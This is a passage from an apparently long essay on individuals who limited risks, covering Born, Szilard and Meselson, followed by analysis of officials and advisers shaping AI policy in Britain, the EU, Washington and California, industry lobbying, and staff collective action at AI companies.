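That September the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, which held enormous derivatives positions, nearly collapsed, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York organised a private rescue of about $3.6 billion. Congress still barred Born's agency from issuing new rules on these contracts for six months. She left in 1999, and in 2000 Congress exempted most of the market from regulation.

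The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) concluded that over-the-counter derivatives contributed significantly to the 2008 financial crisis. During the crisis, the US government rescued the insurer AIG, which had sold protection against bad debts without having the money to pay claims. Four of the ten commissioners dissented from the report. Levitt later said he regretted his part in opposing Born.

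Born might not have been able to prevent the crisis. In 1998 the type of contract that ruined AIG was new and fairly rare, and she had asked questions rather than proposed a rule. A later chair could also have repealed any rule she adopted. Without her, the agency would probably not have raised the subject. But she may also have made deregulation more likely, because the dispute gave her opponents a reason to settle the contracts' legal status permanently.

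Delay worked against her because banks kept selling derivatives while officials in Washington argued about them, and every year the industry had more to lose from new rules. Delay had helped Kelsey because Merrell could not sell its drug while the FDA waited for better evidence.

### Leo Szilard and the secrecy of fission

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, held no official post. His campaign for secrecy therefore fits the definition of individual action only loosely, but nearly everyone he had to persuade ran a laboratory, a department or a journal. In 1933 he had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction, in which an atom hit by a neutron releases more neutrons, which then hit other atoms. He foresaw bombs, patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, Szilard also proposed in 1935 that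 physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the versions he then had in mind. They also disliked secrecy and suspected him of wanting to make money from the patent.

In January 1939 physicists in New York heard that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. Szilard, who was living there by then, asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep further work on fission secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard recalled in his reminiscences, published in *The Intellectual Migration*, that both of them wanted to be conservative. Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

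On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the fission research in Paris. Szilard explained the danger and promised to send a telegram if the Americans agreed on any restrictions. Two days later Joliot got a letter in which Fermi described his own fission research and did not mention secrecy. No telegram came for weeks, and in March the French published their finding that splitting uranium releases neutrons.

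The Columbia physicists had also found that fission releases neutrons, and had just sent their papers to the *Physical Review*. German troops had marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia the day before. Szilard and another Hungarian, Edward Teller, pressed Fermi to hold the papers back, and Fermi agreed to follow the majority. After the French paper appeared, Fermi thought there was no secret left to protect. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons released per fission, which would determine whether a chain reaction was possible.

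He and his friends put together a broad coalition in a few weeks. The physicist Victor Weisskopf sent a telegram to a friend in Joliot's group, proposing that authors send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made each discovery first, but that the journals delay printing them. Two prominent British physicists promised support, a rival group in Washington agreed to hold back its future papers, and he and his friends recruited the editor of the *Physical Review*. Niels Bohr doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion, or that physicists could keep important results from the military, but he agreed to help.

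The French refused to withhold their results. Weart explains that Joliot believed in open science and thought bombs were much further off than nuclear power. If his group kept quiet while others published, it might lose both the credit and the money for further research. The French might also have taken the plan more seriously if Fermi or Bohr had written to them, but as far as they knew, it came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, Smyth's official account for the American government, attributes the refusal to a letter on the subject in the *Physical Review*, which had been sent in before all the Americans had joined the agreement. One laboratory's refusal was enough to end the plan, and most physicists went on publishing for about another year.

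In April 1940, the American physicist Gregory Breit proposed a committee to control publication in American scientific journals. Editors sent it papers they were unsure about publishing, and Breit usually circulated these to a small group of experts, who decided which to withhold. Participation was voluntary, and Smyth reports that the system worked very well. It began just in time to cover two important American findings from that spring, that carbon could slow neutrons in a reactor and that a reactor could produce plutonium, the material used in the Nagasaki bomb. Szilard had asked Fermi to withhold the carbon measurement, and Fermi gave way after George Pegram, a senior colleague at Columbia, agreed with Szilard. German physicists later got a misleading result for carbon and stopped working on it. A published American figure might have corrected them, though it is hard to say how much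 further they would have got.

Without Szilard, there would probably have been no serious attempt at secrecy in 1939. By the spring of 1940 somebody else would very likely have proposed censorship, as Breit in fact did. But Pegram and Eugene Wigner, who had both joined the 1939 discussions, sat on Breit's fission group, and its procedure resembled the earlier plan. Szilard had prepared a solution before most of his colleagues accepted that there was a problem, much as Kingdon's theory of policy windows would suggest. Breit also asked for less than Szilard had, because he needed only the cooperation of American editors, and Joliot could no longer wreck the plan by refusing.

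Secrecy was meant to stop Germany, rather than every country, from building an atomic bomb. In 1939 Szilard was also urging the US government to fund uranium research.

### Matthew Meselson and biological weapons

Unlike Szilard in 1939, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had a friend close to the person who would decide. In 1963 he worked as a summer consultant for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and toured Fort Detrick, the army's centre for biological weapons. In Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview he gave at 94, he recalled asking a colonel there why the army made anthrax. The colonel replied that it would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson concluded that this was the best reason to stop, because it was not in the interest of a rich country with nuclear weapons to help invent a weapon of mass killing that almost anyone could afford.

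Meselson wrote papers for the agency, testified to senators and befriended their assistants. He also knew Henry Kissinger, because Meselson's laboratory was next to Kissinger's Harvard office. When Kissinger became President Nixon's national security adviser in 1969, Meselson ran into him at Boston airport and offered to write him some papers. That July Meselson co-chaired a meeting of 29 scientists, lawyers and arms control experts, including a member of Kissinger's staff. In a report to Kissinger on the meeting, Slater (1969) passed on one participant's idea that the United States might give up biological weapons without waiting for a treaty.

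On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced all use of biological weapons, limited research to defence and ordered the military to get rid of its stocks. According to a record of a phone call that evening, preserved with Slater's letter, Meselson asked Kissinger whether his paper had been useful. Kissinger said it had, and added, "We did it quietly which made it hard to mobilize objection."

Nixon had called biological weapons unpredictable, but their supporters had some evidence on their side. In *nixon decision of 1969*, an email exchange with Meselson, Hoffman (2010) described army reports of tests that had spread live agents over as much as 7,000 square kilometres. But Hoffman also found a memo about errors in the army's calculations. The errors affected 12 of 30 tables of spread and casualty estimates, some of them by a factor of ten.

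Several powerful people already wanted what Meselson wanted. The documents in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) show that Defense Secretary Melvin Laird had asked for a review in April 1969 because he expected growing criticism. Nixon's science advisers had recommended ending the offensive programme and destroying the stocks. By November Laird favoured keeping only research for defence and to guard against technological surprise, and State Department staff advised their secretary to support him. Meselson told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that Nixon "had little hesitation" once the question reached him. Meselson probably helped to shape the arguments, but Nixon might well have made the same decision without him.

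Meselson may have had more effect on a smaller decision a few months later. Toxins are poisons that living things produce, but chemists could expect to make some of them artificially, so it was unclear whether Nixon's earlier decision covered them. The military chiefs wanted to keep the option of toxin weapons, whether the toxins came from living things or from chemists. Meselson thought this was partly because they disliked the precedent of giving anything up. Laird wanted to allow only toxins made by chemists, and the State Department wanted to allow none. In January 1970 Meselson sent Kissinger a paper in which he argued that toxins had little military value, that poorer countries might copy an American programme, and that keeping toxins would damage the president's credibility. He quoted a *Washington Post* editorial's point that Nixon could hardly have given up typhoid to embrace botulism.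 In February Nixon renounced toxins altogether.

Statecraft's introduction to the interview attributes this decision to "one man". Meselson's evidence is that Kissinger later told him only the passage on credibility had mattered to Nixon. The archives support part of the story, because they show that Kissinger's staff summarised the paper for him on 9 February, including the line about botulism. They don't show what Nixon was thinking. After half a century, Meselson also misremembered the editorial as contrasting botulism with nerve gas, when the actual contrast was with typhoid. Still, the agencies disagreed and Nixon had no recorded strong preference, so one good paper could have tipped the decision.

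The risk remained after the United States signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. A congressional investigation later revealed that the CIA had secretly kept some agents and toxins. The Soviet Union, which suspected that the Americans had never stopped their programme, ran a large secret one, and in 1979 an accident at Sverdlovsk released anthrax.

### Power, proof, timing and allies

The five people differed in several ways that could explain their results:

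| Person | Legal power to stop | Burden of proof | Timing | Allies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelsey | Could refuse an incomplete application | Company had to show safety | Could wait 14 months for evidence | Fellow reviewers |
| Boisjoly | None, though his company could object | Engineers had to show danger | One evening | Other engineers, but not senior managers |
| Born | Could propose rules, which Congress could block | She had to justify changing a profitable market | Ten years before the crisis | Few with power |
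| Szilard (1939) | None | He had to justify secrecy before anyone knew a bomb was possible | Months before the war | Many physicists, but not Joliot |
| Meselson | None | The military had to defend weapons under review | During a review | Kissinger, science advisers, Laird on germ weapons |

Legal power was neither necessary nor sufficient for limiting a risk, since Meselson succeeded without any and Born failed despite having some. Whether someone else could undo the person's actions mattered more. Merrell could complain about Kelsey but had no quick way to bypass her, whereas Born's opponents could go to Congress.

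The burden of proof probably mattered most when the evidence was weak. Kelsey and Boisjoly each had a few worrying observations and a plausible mechanism. Kelsey could refuse approval because she was uncertain, while NASA's managers treated Boisjoly's uncertainty as a reason to go ahead with the launch. He might have won under the FDA's rules. This suggests that the person who decides which side must prove its case, often years earlier and in a routine clause, can matter more than the person who later objects.

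Of the five cases, Szilard's campaign comes closest to a controlled comparison, because many of the same physicists considered much the same proposal twice, a year apart. The second attempt succeeded, but by then the war had begun, the proposal came from an established American physicist instead of a recent refugee, and French cooperation was no longer needed. Any of these changes could explain the result. The conditions are even harder to separate across all five cases, because people with more authority also tend to find allies more easily.

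### The dissenters nobody remembers

The people on the Challenger call looked mostly at flights with damaged O-rings and missed the pattern that the flights without damage would have revealed. Anyone who learns about dissent only from famous dissenters risks the same mistake. Suppose that 1,000 engineers and officials warn of a disaster and 50 of them are right. If historians write only about warnings that came before a disaster, every dissenter in their books will have been right, although 95% of those who gave warnings were wrong. Managers who read these books will think they should always listen to dissenters, while those who remember the 950 false alarms will think they can safely ignore the next warning.

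A warning that prevents harm can also seem unnecessary afterwards, because the harm never happens. If Thiokol had stuck to its recommendation, NASA would have launched Challenger on a warmer day, probably without an accident, and Boisjoly might have been remembered as the engineer who delayed a launch because of some soot. Other countries sold thalidomide, and the harm it did there showed that Kelsey was right. If every regulator had refused it, the drug would now be a forgotten sedative, and Merrell's managers could have gone on believing that she had delayed their sales through two Christmas seasons for no good reason.

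Some mistaken warnings survive in archives, but they seldom become famous. In August 1940 Lieutenant Colonel S. V. Constant of US military intelligence advised against employing Fermi and Szilard on secret work. In a report quoted in *The New York Review of Books*, he called Fermi "undoubtedly a Fascist" and Szilard very pro-German. Fermi had left Italy because its race laws threatened his Jewish wife, and Szilard was terrified of the Nazis. Judging security risks was presumably part of Constant's job, so his report may not count as individual action, but he was an official warning about a danger he probably believed was real. Nobody acted on the report, and that November Columbia received a government contract for the chain-reaction work. The *Review* argues that the United States would not have built the atomic bomb if officials had listened to Constant. That may go too far, since British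 scientists had independently concluded that a bomb was feasible, but losing Fermi and Szilard would surely have slowed the American work.

Excessive caution can also harm people, and its victims are harder to identify. A reviewer who wrongly holds up a good drug will rarely meet the patients it would have saved or be blamed for their deaths. The economist Sam Peltzman (1973) estimated that the drug law passed after the thalidomide scandal cut the number of new medicines reaching Americans by more than half. He argued that patients lost more from missing good drugs than they gained from avoiding useless ones, though other economists have disputed his method.

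Fame also tends to give one person most of the credit. The FDA's official biography, *Frances Oldham Kelsey*, describes a reviewer who refused to approve thalidomide despite constant pressure from the company, but Kelsey called the work "really a team effort". She received a presidential award in August 1962 as a last-minute addition to a list already announced. She said the group around Senator Estes Kefauver had put her name forward. A heroine was useful to Kefauver because he was trying to pass the new drug law at the time.

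Researchers could reduce the bias by starting from records that people made before they knew the outcome. They could use the FDA's files from 1960, for instance, to find out how often reviewers sent applications back and how many of those drugs later proved safe. They could use NASA's records of objections before launches in the same way. Historians would still have to decide what would have happened if the unsold drugs had been sold and the grounded rockets launched, but they could at least compare Kelsey and Boisjoly with ordinary colleagues.

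## Officials and advisers who made or blocked AI policy

Historians can now read the papers behind the decisions on thalidomide and germ weapons, but most of the papers behind AI policy are still closed. The people who took part are often the only witnesses to what they did. In four recent cases, from Britain, the European Union, Washington and California, official records establish some of the dates and the wording of some documents, and they show that some of the participants' accounts are wrong.

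### A testing institute in Britain

In April 2023 the British government created a taskforce to evaluate foundation models, large AI models that developers can adapt to many uses. Civil Service World's *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* calls it a government start-up that aimed to build the first such team inside a G7 government. Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who chaired the government's research agency ARIA, helped design it, according to TIME. He was on first-name terms with the heads of the leading AI companies. He argued that governments had protocols for communicating with one another but none for communicating with OpenAI or Anthropic.

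Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, had just published an essay in the *Financial Times* calling for a slowdown in the race towards "God-like AI" when he became chair of the UK government's AI taskforce. He took up the post on 12 June, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's register, *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*. On 2 November, at the end of an international summit, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's government made the taskforce permanent as the AI Safety Institute. Hogarth stayed on as chair, according to the government's announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, which also praised four months of team-building.

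These dates limit the credit each man can take. The taskforce existed before Hogarth arrived, so his main contribution was probably to turn a plan into a working team. The evidence for Clifford's part in the design is a magazine profile that quotes him. Ministers made the formal decision, and the science secretary presented the founding paper, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), to Parliament.

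Supporters of the institute thought companies should not be the only ones to examine their own models. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) stresses that the institute's researchers avoid the conflicts of interest they would face in industry. Some critics thought talk of extreme future risks distracted from harms people already suffered, such as biased decisions. Others pointed out that the institute was not a regulator. It relied on companies for access and could not stop them from releasing a model.

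The US government announced a similar institute the same week, so Britain might well have set up some kind of testing body without either man. It is less clear that an ordinary civil service unit could have hired researchers away from the leading laboratories.

The Labour government that took office in July 2024 kept the institute but renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. Ministers said it would concentrate on threats such as cyberattacks and not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute has therefore outlasted the prime minister who created it, though its purpose has changed somewhat. It still relies on its founders, and lists Hogarth as its chair and Henry de Zoete, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, as its director.

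### The drafter of the EU's AI Act

Gabriele Mazzini had more control over a text than either Clifford or Hogarth. He had worked for the EU in the 2000s, left to study in the United States, and stayed to work on a project that used technology to help poor communities. According to IESE, a Spanish business school, he came back in 2017 because he wanted to work on policy for new technologies. By the time the European Commission decided in 2019 to regulate AI, he had spent two years on the legal questions, and he led the drafting.

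Mazzini's position at the European Commission was powerful because only the Commission can formally propose EU laws. Its April 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted uses of AI by risk and put strict duties on high-risk uses such as hiring and education. In Spence's *The inside story of the EU's AI Act*, an interview written up in Mazzini's own words, Mazzini defends the rules on hiring by pointing to an Amazon recruitment tool that turned out to be biased.

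Mazzini objects that the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, later kept adding obligations instead of refining the text. One addition was a ban on software that infers emotions in schools and workplaces. He thinks such software could help pupils and that safeguards would have been enough.

The biggest addition to the AI Act, rules for general-purpose models, followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, when the Council was a week from finishing its draft. Mazzini told the Swiss newspaper *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* in September 2025 that lawmakers felt enormous time pressure and attached these rules to a law designed without them. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* quotes him as saying, "I now have doubts about whether AI technology should be regulated at all." He wanted the EU to stop the law or change it substantially.

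Mazzini mostly blames other people's changes to the Act, but the chronology only partly supports him. Silicon Continent notes that the high-risk rules, including those for education, predate the rush over ChatGPT. Erixon, in *Should the EU Pause its AI Act?*, remembers Mazzini as a thoughtful official but finds serious problems in the law's basic concepts. Both critics dislike the Act as a whole, which gives them reasons to fault the original, but anyone can check that the 2021 proposal already covered education.

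Mazzini left the Commission in July 2024. Two months later, a member of the European Parliament asked the Commission whether it shared his regrets about the AI Act (European Parliament, *Fears and regrets expressed by Gabriele Mazzini about the Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2024). The act was already in force, and Mazzini, its main drafter, had no special power to withdraw it.

### Cédric O and the foundation-model rules

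After serving as France's junior minister for digital affairs until May 2022, Cédric O tried to change the same law from outside government. In April 2023 he co-founded Mistral AI, a French developer of foundation models, and he advised it on public affairs until February 2024. These dates come from a parliamentary inquiry that questioned him under oath in May 2026 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 45*, 2026).

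In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to impose obligations on the developers of foundation models. Cédric O helped initiate an open letter in which 150 European companies warned that the AI Act would damage Europe's competitiveness. On 18 November, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper calling for a code of conduct instead of binding rules for these models. The dispute nearly caused the whole law to fail. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a member of the European Parliament, said in IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure* that after one meeting he would have put the law's chances at zero to 10%.

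O told the inquiry that the law should regulate what people do with AI, just as it forbids hitting someone with a hammer but does not regulate hammers. He thought it made no sense to impose duties on a model based on the computing power used to train it, regardless of whether it studied clouds or recommended cat videos. He would accept strict rules for risky uses, or for companies with a very large number of users. Cyrielle Chatelain, the inquiry's rapporteur, replied that a hammer does not decide where to strike. Supporters of the rules also argued that developers cannot fully predict how these models will behave, and that a bias in one model can spread to every product built on it.

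Some of O's testimony is hard to reconcile with the record. He said the provisions he objected to had appeared in September 2023, but Parliament had already adopted its version in June. He also said developers of the most powerful models must seek authorisation, but the Act requires them to notify the Commission and manage the risks.

He also insisted that his views had not changed "one iota". As a minister in 2022, he had told a conference in New York, "As far as I'm concerned, we need more regulation." But he said this before ChatGPT existed and did not mention foundation models, so the remark contradicts him less than it seems to. In 2026 he regretted the delay to the rules on high-risk AI, although the rules would burden his new company, which sells educational AI to parents. His views may well have been sincere, but his stake in Mistral gave him a strong reason to hold them.

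Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, argues that Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha decisively influenced the outcome. Mistral had only 22 employees, yet it met a senior Commission official about two months after it was founded and was represented at a dinner with President Emmanuel Macron. Another guest, the founder of the start-up Dust, marvelled that he had said something one week and heard the state announce it the next. PYMNTS reported that Catherine Morin-Desailly said in the French Senate that "we know" O and Mistral had influenced the government's position.

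None of this shows how much O himself changed French policy. Fortune (2023) calls him a close ally of Macron, but also notes that the German government enthusiastically backed Aleph Alpha, which met ministers and state secretaries 12 times in six months. France already wanted a national champion in AI. Without O, the French government would probably still have resisted the rules, perhaps later or with less detailed arguments.

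The opposition only partly succeeded. The compromise of December 2023 kept transparency duties for general-purpose models and added heavier ones above a threshold of training computation. Corporate Europe Observatory wrote in March 2024 that only GPT-4 exceeded the threshold, and Mistral's chief executive called the compromise "perfectly manageable". Training runs have since grown, so the threshold covers more companies each year.

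France had tried to limit O's influence in advance. Its ethics authority, the HATVP, barred him from lobbying his main former ministries until May 2025. He also had to wait three years after he stopped working with a minister or staff member before lobbying them. HATVP's *Délibération n° 2022-189 du 14 juin 2022* (2022) does not mention the president, who is not a member of the government under the French constitution. The authority also barred O from holding stakes in companies he had dealt with in certain ways as a minister, such as by supervising them. Mistral did not exist yet, so it was not one of them. The authority did not forbid him to own shares in technology companies generally, contrary to Corporate Europe Observatory's claim.

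In June, Electron Libre's *The HATVP is investigating a case against Cédric O* (2024) reported that the authority had opened a file on him. In September, HATVP's *Délibération n° 2024-222 du 27 septembre 2024* (2024) approved his next company with similar limits and found nothing in the project to suggest that he had mishandled conflicts of interest in office. That finding did not concern his work for Mistral.

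### Washington's orders and advisers

In the United States, advisers got quicker results by working through the president, because they could act within months without a vote in Congress. Bruce Reed, Joe Biden's deputy chief of staff, oversaw an executive order on AI with advisers including Ben Buchanan and Arati Prabhakar, and Biden signed it on 30 October 2023. The order used the Defense Production Act, a law from 1950, to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government, and it gave federal agencies dozens of tasks with deadlines. Opponents thought it stretched an emergency law too far, and Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to repeal the order because it "hinders AI Innovation".

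Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he ordered his staff to write an AI Action Plan. The plan appeared in July under the names of Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, David Sacks, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state. Dean Ball, who worked in the White House science office for a few months that year, describes himself as its primary staff drafter. His account is plausible, but the published text does not show who wrote or insisted on which part.

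The plan called for agencies to remove rules that held AI back. It also called for the government to test advanced models for national security risks, and for federally funded laboratories to use synthetic DNA suppliers that screen their customers. Some of the concerns behind Biden's order therefore outlasted it. As in Britain, these concerns fared better when presented as matters of security rather than safety.

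Sacks's main campaign was against state laws on AI. He argued that companies could not follow fifty sets of rules while competing with China. Opponents, including several Republican governors, replied that Congress had passed nothing to replace the state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. On 11 December Trump signed an order in which he told the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. Because a president cannot repeal state laws himself, he also asked Sacks and Kratsios to draft a law for Congress that would override them.

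The order describes the job Sacks received, but it doesn't show how much he influenced Trump's decision to sign it. *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) reports that the technology industry had been lobbying for the same thing. A different adviser with the same backers might have produced a similar order.

By June 2026 Sacks had left for an advisory council and his colleague Sriram Krishnan was preparing to leave. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) reported that Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council was continuing their work, including the push to override state laws. But cabinet members with other concerns had also gained influence. That month Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls by letter on Anthropic's newest models, which led to their withdrawal. This in effect created a licensing system, although the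 administration opposed AI regulation. Amazon had raised safety concerns about Anthropic with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

The departures may have contributed to this, but the models had also become more capable, and Sacks might have had to accept similar controls had he stayed. Axios relied partly on unnamed officials for its account of who was gaining or losing influence, and such sources often have favourites. Ball, who had left government by then, told Axios that the strategy behind a programme to export American AI no longer mattered to the people making decisions. Trump had launched that programme less than a year earlier.

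The Chief AI Officers Council, which coordinates the use of AI across federal agencies, kept its form between the Biden and Trump administrations, but Denford and colleagues found that its emphasis shifted from managing risks to speeding up adoption. They also report that 89% of Trump's council members came from government jobs, compared with 19% of Biden's. That comparison is shaky because they classified Biden's members by their previous job and Trump's by their current one, and Trump's council had only nine members.

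### California's second attempt

The 99-to-1 vote protected the work of Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. In February 2024 he introduced SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write safety plans, be able to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass deaths. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that did not comply.

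Wiener said the bill mostly asked companies to do what they had already promised. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it. OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker. Opponents argued that it would hurt developers who share their models openly, drive companies out of the state, and regulate something that should be left to the federal government. Wiener weakened the bill in August, and Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

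California's legislature passed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. An override was unlikely, since the legislature had not overridden a governor's veto in more than forty years. Newsom wrote that the bill could give the public a false sense of security because it covered only the largest models, and that it ignored whether a model was being used in a risky setting. He asked a group of experts to propose a better approach, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill.

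The group's June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. Wiener rewrote a smaller bill, SB 53, to match these recommendations. The bill requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents to the state within 15 days and protect staff who report danger. It leaves out the vetoed bill's shutdown requirement and broad duty to prevent disasters. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after his veto.

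SB 53 also applies only to models trained with very large amounts of computing power, and its main duties fall on companies with revenue above $500 million. Newsom's stated objection to the first bill therefore applies to the second too, and can't fully explain the veto. The lighter duties, the weaker opposition from industry and the experts' support probably mattered more.

Few other legislators were preparing such a bill, so Wiener made a large difference at the start. Newsom had a large effect later because he alone could stop it. The result fell between what the two men had wanted in 2024. Wiener had a text ready when the experts reported, which is the kind of preparation advised in the theory of policy windows.

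### Keeping AI out of party quarrels

Earlier state AI laws caused much less trouble. Schiff and two co-authors examined laws that passed in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois between 2019 and 2022, when states were considering about 150 AI bills. They found that policy entrepreneurs often engaged in "subsystem shopping", choosing the policy area where a proposal would meet the least resistance. For example, someone worried about biased software could present it as an insurance pricing problem and avoid policing, where the parties already had fixed positions.

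The entrepreneurs also chose their witnesses and remedies carefully. Academics were credible to both parties, whereas civil rights groups or technology executives could alienate one of them. Flexible measures caused fewer disputes than strict ones. These tactics worked because AI was not yet identified with either party. They became harder to use once legislators linked AI to subjects that already divided the parties, lobbyists coordinated their efforts, and bills moved from studying AI to restricting it.

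The case studies include only laws that passed, so they cannot show how often the same tactics failed. About 2% of the legislators invited to take the accompanying survey responded. Even so, the findings fit Wiener's second attempt, in which an expert report and milder duties made the bill easier to sign. They also suggest that the measures most likely to attract bipartisan support may be the ones that constrain companies least.

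### How companies influence officials

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, studied the pressure from the other side. In early 2024 they conducted 17 interviews with experts from government, universities and civil society, mostly in the United States, about how the AI industry influences policy. They showed each interviewee a list of possible methods and asked which mattered most:

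| Method | What it involves | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Deciding which problems and solutions people discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding or promoting researchers | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts or releasing only favourable ones | 9 |

Most of these methods don't require anyone to block a bill openly. A lobbyist can push officials to regulate the companies that use a model instead of the company that built it. Executives can tell politicians that only "builders" understand the technology, and one interviewee thought politicians liked to be seen with a "cool tech CEO". Another described an executive whose many friendships gave his company more influence. Only one interviewee mentioned deliberate delay, in the bodies that write technical standards.

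Officials who move to companies take their contacts with them. Two experts independently brought up O and Mistral. Another recalled that a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had joined Microsoft, which became the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI. Companies also help pay for technical staff in government. These staff may improve badly written rules, but one interviewee said that they also make the strictest forms of regulation less likely.

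Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture as industry influence that produces a policy against the public interest. Most of the people they interviewed did not think American AI policy had reached that point, though they disagreed about what the public interest required. The interviewees mainly feared weak rules or none. Only three discussed the older worry that big companies use strict rules to keep out competitors. No one from a company that develops general-purpose models was interviewed, so those companies' views are missing.

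A newer study, the AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, lists 27 patterns of corporate influence and looks for them in 100 articles. Like the interviews, it is better at showing which methods companies use than how often they succeed.

Wei and colleagues recommend stricter ethics reviews for departing officials, better pay for regulators, and earlier access to policymaking for groups outside industry. O's case shows the difficulty with stricter reviews, because the authority set its limits before he had chosen an employer and relied on later monitoring to enforce them.

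### What it takes to undo a decision

How long a person's influence lasts seems to depend less on the person than on who can reverse the result:

| Result | Who can undo it | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| British institute | Ministers | A new government renamed it and narrowed its work |
| EU AI Act | Parliament and Council, if the Commission proposes it | The EU moved to delay the high-risk rules |
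| Biden's executive order | Any later president | Trump revoked it after 15 months |
| Trump's order on state laws | Any later president | By June 2026 Congress had not set national rules |
| California's SB 53 | The state legislature and governor, or Congress | It took effect in January 2026 |

The advisers who worked fastest produced the policies that were easiest to undo. Reed and Buchanan avoided Congress, and their executive order lasted only until the next president took office. Wiener needed two bills and a change of approach, but his law will stay in force after he and Newsom leave office unless someone gathers the votes to repeal it.

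The British institute survived a change of government although no law protected it. By then it had staff and working relationships with companies, and it had few powerful enemies because it could not forbid anything. One of Nathan and Hyams's interviewees expected the same of any project with a budget.

When a policy is durable, its mistakes last too. Silicon Continent attributes the AI Act's persistence to the incentives of EU institutions. It argues that the Commission has little money to spend, so its officials make their careers by passing laws, and that repeal would require the people who fought over the Act's wording to admit they were wrong. This fits well with the experience of Mazzini, who could do a great deal to start the law but almost nothing to stop it.

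### The objection that nobody elected them

Voters elected Biden, Macron and Newsom, but not Reed, O or Mazzini. One objection is that people who shape the law in a democracy should answer to those who live under it. An adviser who persuades a busy minister uses public power without having to defend it in an election. This is just as troubling when the adviser wants stricter safety rules as when he wants none, but people tend to notice it only when they dislike the result. The secrecy that helped Meselson's cause in 1969 would look sinister in a campaign to weaken a safety law.

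Defenders of advisers reply that elected politicians still decide. Two institutions rewrote much of Mazzini's draft against his wishes, and Newsom was free to ignore his experts. This argument is weaker when nobody else sees the adviser's choices, because a minister cannot consider an option that her adviser left out of the briefing. It is also weaker when policy takes the form of letters to individual companies under unpublished standards, a practice Axios described in Washington.

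Another reply is that politicians cannot govern a technical subject without help. Mazzini recalled that some policymakers struggled to tell automation from intelligence. If officials with relevant knowledge kept quiet out of modesty, ministers would hear mainly from companies, which already have better information and more time to present it. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, 78% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with corporate interests. But the "builders" in Wei's interviews also offered their expertise as a reason to trust them, so expertise alone cannot justify influence. Experts can say how a model is likely to fail, but they have no special authority over how much risk the public should bear.

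Elected officials can lack independence too. Critics of the French position complained that President Macron listened to a few founders. Removing every unelected adviser would leave politicians just as open to influence from people they meet socially.

These replies justify advice more easily than hidden or self-interested influence, so disputes in practice are often about disclosure and money. Hogarth had to declare his outside interests when he joined the British taskforce. In 2026 the European Commission appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe, who sat on the boards of C3.ai and Google Cloud, as its special envoy for industrial AI. The Commission said he would suspend those roles until his term ended in March 2027, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission says it has put “robust safeguards” in place* (2026).

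Campaigners did not think this was enough, because Snabe also owned millions of euros' worth of shares in AI companies. In Transparency International EU's *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment*, they called on the Commission to cancel the appointment. The Commission evidently wanted someone who knew the industry from the inside, and people with that knowledge usually have money in it. A government can ask them to sell their shares, but some will then refuse the job, so it may have to choose between an adviser with a conflict of interest and one who knows less.

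## Collective pressure by staff at AI companies

Most of the engineers and ethics staff who described their objections to researchers in 2023 had acted alone or in small teams, and their employers could usually ignore or replace them. But sometimes hundreds of people at an AI company have objected together. In 2018 Google's staff got the company to drop a military contract. In 2023 OpenAI's staff helped bring back a chief executive whom the board had dismissed. Two open letters in 2026 had less clear results.

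### Google and Project Maven

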